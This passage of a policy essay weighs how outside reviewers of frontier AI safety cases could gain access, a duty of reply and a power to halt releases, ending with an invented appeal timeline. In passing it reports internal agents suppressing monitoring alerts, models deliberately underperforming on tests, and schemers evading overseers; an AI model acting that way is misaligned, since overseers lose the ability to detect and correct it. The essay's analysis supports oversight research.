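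The same threat could make companies less open. California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer to write fewer such reports and to keep reviewers away from its worst incidents. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by requiring the disclosures, so that hiding an incident would carry more legal risk than reporting it. Illinois and California already do this for the most serious incidents, but many of Illinois's reporting categories apply only after someone has been harmed, so a developer could keep many near misses to itself.

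## Whether review that developers may ignore is enough

Most outside reviewers of frontier AI cannot require even a written reply from developers, though a judge may eventually order OpenAI to change its practices. The table compares these reviewers with those in older industries.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | May the reviewer publish without consent? | Must anyone answer? | Who can stop the activity |
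|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's reports, March and May 2026 | Anthropic | Unredacted report, answers to questions | No | No | Anthropic |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Nearly what an employee sees | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | No | Anthropic |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Partly, because of redactions and the attestation rule | No | OpenAI |
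| Google DeepMind's scheming case | The reviewers themselves | Public documents | Yes | No | Google DeepMind |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | Documents needed for the audit | No, the developer publishes a redacted copy | No | No one, on the audit alone |
| EU AI Office | The law | The developer's report, and the model if necessary | The public gets a summary at most | Yes, to the office | European Commission |
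| Nimrod safety case | Ministry of Defence | Full reports, which the adviser did not read | The review was internal | Only if the adviser refused to sign | Ministry of Defence |
| British oil platforms | The law | The safety case and the platform | The regulator does not depend on publicity | Yes, before acceptance | The regulator |
| Nuclear weapons plants | The law | Plants, staff and records | Yes, apart from protected information | Yes, in 45 days | Secretary of Energy, or the President for severe threats |
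| NTSB advice on aviation | The law | Accident evidence | Yes | Yes, in 90 days | FAA |
| FDA committees | FDA | Trial results | The votes are public | Yes, in 90 days | FDA |
| NASA's panel before *Columbia* | NASA | NASA's programmes | Yes | By custom, with no deadline | NASA |

Google DeepMind's critics could publish freely but saw only public documents, while METR saw private material at Anthropic but needed permission to publish. METR's new terms with Anthropic largely end this trade-off between access and freedom to publish, but Anthropic still doesn't have to respond to METR, and METR can't block a model's release.

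### Scoring the AI arrangements

The six tests drawn earlier from theories of dissent give the following results for five AI arrangements.

| Test | METR inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Review of Google DeepMind's case | Illinois audit | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Partly: staff may talk to METR, but Anthropic chose METR | Partly: OpenAI chose the assessors and limits whom they can interview | Yes: anyone can criticize a published case | No: only the developer's auditor takes part | Partly: a scientific panel can raise an alarm |
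| Information | Yes: access is close to an employee's | Partly: OpenAI selects the material | Partly: the case was detailed, but internal records were closed | Partly: there is no express right to interview staff or test models | Partly: the office sees the argument, most critics don't |
| A forum | Partly: METR can publish, but Anthropic judges the objection | Partly: reports are public, but OpenAI judges them | Partly: a published paper, with no hearing at the company | Partly: the attorney general gets a redacted copy | Yes: a public body examines the argument |
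| Shared standards | Partly: METR grades its objections openly, but Anthropic sets the thresholds | Partly: Apollo has stated the claims it will test | Partly: the method is public, but Google DeepMind had not adopted it | Partly: the developer writes the policy it must follow | Partly: the code has criteria, but developers judge acceptable risk first |
| An answer owed | No: Anthropic answers by choice | No: the terms require none | No: there is no known public reply | No: the developer only has to publish | Partly: developers answer the office, not their evaluators |
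| A real chance of change | Partly: Anthropic has revised reports, but no known decision about a model | No: the first assessments are not tied to a release | No: the review came 13 months after the release | Partly: the state can punish a broken promise, but not a weak argument | Partly: the Commission can restrict a model, but the power is new |

Adding up the scores would mislead, because failing one test can cancel out success on another. A reviewer with excellent access achieves little if the developer never reads the report. The EU does best, mainly because someone outside the company can act on a bad safety argument.

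### Three ways to ignore a reviewer

A developer that is free to ignore a review can stay silent, refuse with reasons, or go ahead while the dispute is still open.

A developer that doesn't respond to reviewers violates Longino's norm of uptake. It also lacks what Mill thought justified confidence, since a challenge does little to support a claim if nobody has tried to answer it. Solomon would allow a developer not to respond to critics who have nothing new to say, but only after someone has examined the objection.

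Longino can accept a reasoned refusal, whereas Pettit would object that the developer is judging its own case. Anthropic's redactions in November are an example. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish defended the cuts partly on safety grounds, arguing that helping other developers go faster would make the risks worse. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when it would be most useful for other experts to see it. Someone independent with access to the full text could have weighed these two considerations.

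For Anderson, going ahead during a dispute is a problem when the damage is hard to undo. A developer can correct a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but nobody can take back a method for making a biological weapon once a model has revealed it. Pettit would add that the people at risk had no way to stop the developer. Longino's theory is less useful here because scientists can usually keep working while they argue.

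The older institutions remove different combinations of these freedoms. The Secretary of Energy must answer the nuclear safety board but can usually refuse its advice and carry on. A North Sea operator can argue with the regulator, but it can't start production on a new platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. Every AI developer in the table keeps all three freedoms when dealing with its private reviewers.

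### Access, independence and the evidence for them

The EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time, and combines these into three levels of access.

- AL1 gives evaluators "black-box" access, so they can question the model and read its answers, but they get minimal information about it. The paper suggests this for minor updates or low-risk models.
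- AL2 adds "grey-box" access to some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. It suits a large jump in ability.
- AL3 gives "white-box" access, which includes the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it, along with comprehensive information. It suits a step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results.

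More access to a model should help evaluators find dangerous abilities that the developer missed and avoid false alarms. A model that does badly on a biology test may be incapable, or it may be refusing to help or deliberately underperforming. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning or retrain it has a better chance of telling which.

Matching the access level to the model is difficult. A developer that believes an update is minor will offer AL1, but evidence to the contrary may appear only with deeper access. The reviewer should therefore be able to ask for a higher level when early results look odd.

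The time reviewers get varies as much as their access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an ordinary API over 10 working days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

The levels are designed for testing models, so they are an incomplete guide to reviewing safety cases. METR discovered that Anthropic had been too confident about its chain-of-thought training by asking questions, not by examining the model's internal activity. A safety case reviewer may need training records, minutes of decisions and private conversations more than deeper access to the model.

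Reviewers with access could take a developer's secrets to rivals, and word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire. They also recommend a single contact person so that reviewers don't take up too much staff time.

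Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the top level, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

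The paper's other proposals would fix several weaknesses in the current arrangements. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and a finding would expire when the assumptions behind it no longer held. However, the eight principles in the paper's summary do not include a duty to answer findings, so a company could ignore the report even if the auditor satisfied all eight.

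Reviewers' financial independence from developers is already an issue. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to work as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, although evaluators argue in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the developer. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access and free use of models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. In August, it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months (METR's list of updates). Donations on that scale can keep one reviewer independent but may not support enough reviewers for the whole industry.

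The evidence for the rights that reviewers seem to need is uneven:

| Right | Main support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body chooses and pays the reviewer | The Gujarat trial, in which false reports fell by about 80% | Strong for factory audits, untested for safety arguments |
| Somebody rechecks part of the reviewer's work | The same trial, which tested it only as part of a package | Moderate |
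| Full records, and time to return with questions | Anthropic's correction in 2025 and the missing Hugging Face transcripts | Case histories |
| Private interviews with staff | The dismissals at OpenAI | Mostly argument |
| Publication without the developer's consent | The NTSB's long record of public advice | Mostly argument |
| A reasoned answer by a deadline | The rules for the Energy and Transportation departments | Argument, since no one has compared similar bodies with and without it |
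| A body that can stop the activity | The decline in serious offshore leaks | Weak evidence and a strong argument where harm is irreversible |

Lawmakers should not drop the last four rights for lack of experiments, because a trial that let half of all dangerous models go ahead unchecked would be unethical. They should instead test the cheaper measures and change them if they fail. Private interviews are a sensible place to start. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues feared a search of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if that fear is unfounded, engineers who feel it are unlikely to volunteer bad news in front of a manager.

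### The case for leaving review advisory

The best argument for advisory review is that it has already improved a lot without any law requiring it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. By October 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic, which could no longer veto its findings.

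Defenders of advisory review can reasonably argue that developers would have disclosed less to a reviewer who could shut them down. A company that fears a binding decision has reason to have lawyers write its safety cases and leave out doubts that an engineer would have admitted. Google DeepMind itself noted 10 of the 20 defeaters on its reviewers' list, and a more defensive author might have mentioned none.

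Reviewers also make mistakes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to use tests to learn much about how a model behaves elsewhere. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the results become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Reviewers' mistakes can also be too reassuring. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic.

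If reviewers had a veto, they could block more sound safety cases than flawed ones. Suppose 10 of 100 safety cases are flawed, and reviewers find a fatal flaw in half of those but wrongly object to 10% of the 90 sound cases. They would stop 5 flawed cases and 9 sound ones, so 64% of the stops would be mistakes. Some of the delayed models might have been safer than the ones they were replacing.

Developers also have a reason to try to capture review if it is binding. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that Mowshowitz considers stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He lists a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the draft would override parts of state law and make it enormously difficult for the government to block a model. If a weak binding rule stopped states from doing more, it could leave the public worse off than a strong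 advisory one.

Publicity can change a company's behavior even when no one has the legal power to compel it. According to Reuters, Anthropic became more open in its talks with evaluators around the time that Reuters revealed how much control over publication Anthropic had wanted. The timing doesn't prove that the article caused the change, but embarrassment probably played a part.

These are good arguments for keeping some reviewers advisory, but weaker arguments against all binding rules. Publicity only works on facts the public can see, and developers still decide much of what the public sees. The improvements in access also came in a year of serious incidents and intense public attention. If they depended on that pressure, they could disappear when attention moves elsewhere. OpenAI's four agreements in November had already fallen short of what Sam Altman had promised in September.

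### What a duty to answer adds

A duty to answer reviewers' objections leaves the decision with the developer, so a mistaken reviewer can't stop anything. The developer must still examine each objection and commit to a reason that others can check later. This takes little work when the developer has a good answer, because it should have considered the most serious objections before writing its safety case.

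The procedure also makes it riskier for a developer to reject a reviewer's warning out of convenience, because the refusal could count against the developer in court if the warning proves correct. A record showing that the refusal was careful and reasonable could help the developer.

American agencies have found ways to avoid duties to respond to outside reviewers. NASA agreed with advice it was not fully carrying out, and the Energy Department did not clearly accept or reject its board's advice on the Pantex plant. The FDA can ask for less advice. A useful duty would therefore require developers to accept or reject each serious objection and set a date for each repair, and would let the reviewer decide whether the repair was adequate. The review itself would also have to be mandatory.

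The public needs to see developers' answers as well. In 2025, Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of assumptions helped METR, but METR could not publish them, so everyone else had to take METR's word. Some details have to stay secret, but a developer can usually say whether it accepts an objection, and broadly why, without revealing how it trained a model.

Requiring developers to answer reviewers' objections would probably have worked well for the survey of 16 employees, because Anthropic had no good reason to count a missing response as a no and would have been embarrassed to put a bad reason in writing. The requirement would work less well for a disagreement about whether human overseers could catch a scheming model, since a clever author can always find a plausible reply.

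### What a power to stop adds

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that "merely reviewing a model without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. That is too strong as a general rule, because METR's reviews have corrected errors without any power to punish. The claim is much more convincing for irreversible disasters, because a developer's reasons for rejecting a review don't help the victims, even if they are well argued and published on time.

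Giving reviewers the power to stop a launch also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. *Columbia*'s engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger, whereas a North Sea operator has to show that its installation is safe. An AI developer close to a planned launch may easily dismiss a doubt as too speculative unless someone else has to agree.

Nimrod shows the limits of this argument, since the people who could have rejected its safety case had not read the reports properly. In the earlier formula, the power to reject a safety case raises the response rate but not the detection rate. A regulator that finds 30% of serious flaws and has every one repaired removes as many as an advisory reviewer that finds 50% and persuades the developer to repair 60% of those. In this example, giving the advisory reviewer that power would lead to fewer repairs if it made developers so secretive that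 detection fell below 30%.

One way to avoid that trade-off is to have a reviewer inside the developer look for flaws and a separate body decide what happens when the reviewer and the developer can't agree. This also filters out some of the reviewer's mistakes. In the example with 100 safety cases, an appeal body that judged 80% of objections correctly would stop 4 flawed cases and, on average, 1.8 sound ones. About 69% of the stops would then be justified, compared with 36% under the reviewer's veto. But one of the five flawed cases the reviewer had caught would go ahead.

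### One dispute, from filing to appeal

The schedule below shows how such a system could handle a single claim, using an invented developer, dates and rules. The developer plans to release a model on April 19, 2027. Its safety policy requires stricter security if AI doubles the pace of its research, and its safety case claims that this has not happened. Its data resemble METR's findings at Anthropic, with progress 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

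1. March 1: the developer gives the reviewer its full safety case, the records behind it and the right to interview staff privately. A public body has chosen the reviewer from a list of qualified groups.
2. March 22: the reviewer files its objections and grades them. Only those that could overturn a main conclusion require a formal answer. The reviewer files one, which is that the interval includes values on both sides of 2, so the data can't show that the pace has less than doubled.
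3. April 5: the developer's written answer is due. It rejects the objection because its best estimate is below 2 and because new computer chips, not just AI, contributed to the speed-up.
4. April 12: the reviewer replies that the developer has not measured how much the chips contributed. It sends the developer the text it intends to publish, as notice and not for approval, which is how METR handled the draft of its report on four companies. The developer has a week to reconsider.
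5. April 19: the developer has not changed its mind, so the reviewer publishes the objection and both sets of reasons. If the developer has cut anything, the reviewer describes the scope of the cuts and says whether it accepts the reasons for them, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report. The release waits, and the dispute goes to an appeal body.
6. May 3: the appeal body gives its decision, with reasons.

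The appeal body should not simply hold the model until the two sides agree, because waiting for the data to settle the question could take years. If the estimate stayed at 1.9, the interval's margin above it would have to shrink from 0.9 to just under 0.1 for the whole interval to fall below 2. Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a ninefold reduction would take about 81 times as much data.

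A better decision would be to let the release go ahead but require the developer to act as if it had crossed the threshold. The developer made the claim, so it should bear the consequences of being unable to prove it. METR's position in November was similar in one respect. It thought Anthropic might have crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

Holding back the public release would also do little about this danger, because the developer's own researchers would still be using the model to build its successor. The stricter security should therefore apply inside the company from March 22, when the reviewer files the objection. If the reviewer is wrong, the developer will have taken six weeks of unnecessary precautions.

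Until a law creates an appeal body, a committee of the company's board could hear appeals. It could see trade secrets without much difficulty, and the White House Accord already calls for an independent committee that makes sure the company fixes problems. At OpenAI, the nonprofit is another candidate. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the nonprofit kept full control over safety decisions when the company restructured and must answer for how it handled the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, which is different from having the power to settle one.

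Pettit would probably consider a board committee too close to the company, and NASA's replacement of its panel members is a reason to agree with him. A regulator would be more independent but might be slower and know less about the model. The committee could decide first, by May 3, and the regulator could then take only the cases in which the reviewer still believes people could die. An emergency limit on the model would stay in force while the regulator considered the case.

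The full process takes nine weeks, as long as METR's review of one section of an Anthropic report in the spring of 2026. If the developer finished its safety case seven weeks before the planned release, the model would be delayed only if an objection remained unresolved, and then by two weeks. If one release in five went to appeal, the average delay would be under three days.

The delay would be much longer for a developer that finished its safety case on the day it wanted to launch. It would have to wait three weeks even if there were no serious objections, and nine weeks if there was a dispute. Developers would have a strong reason to write their safety cases earlier, but later training may change the model that an early case describes. The reviewer would have to check the changes before release, and a large enough change would restart the review period.
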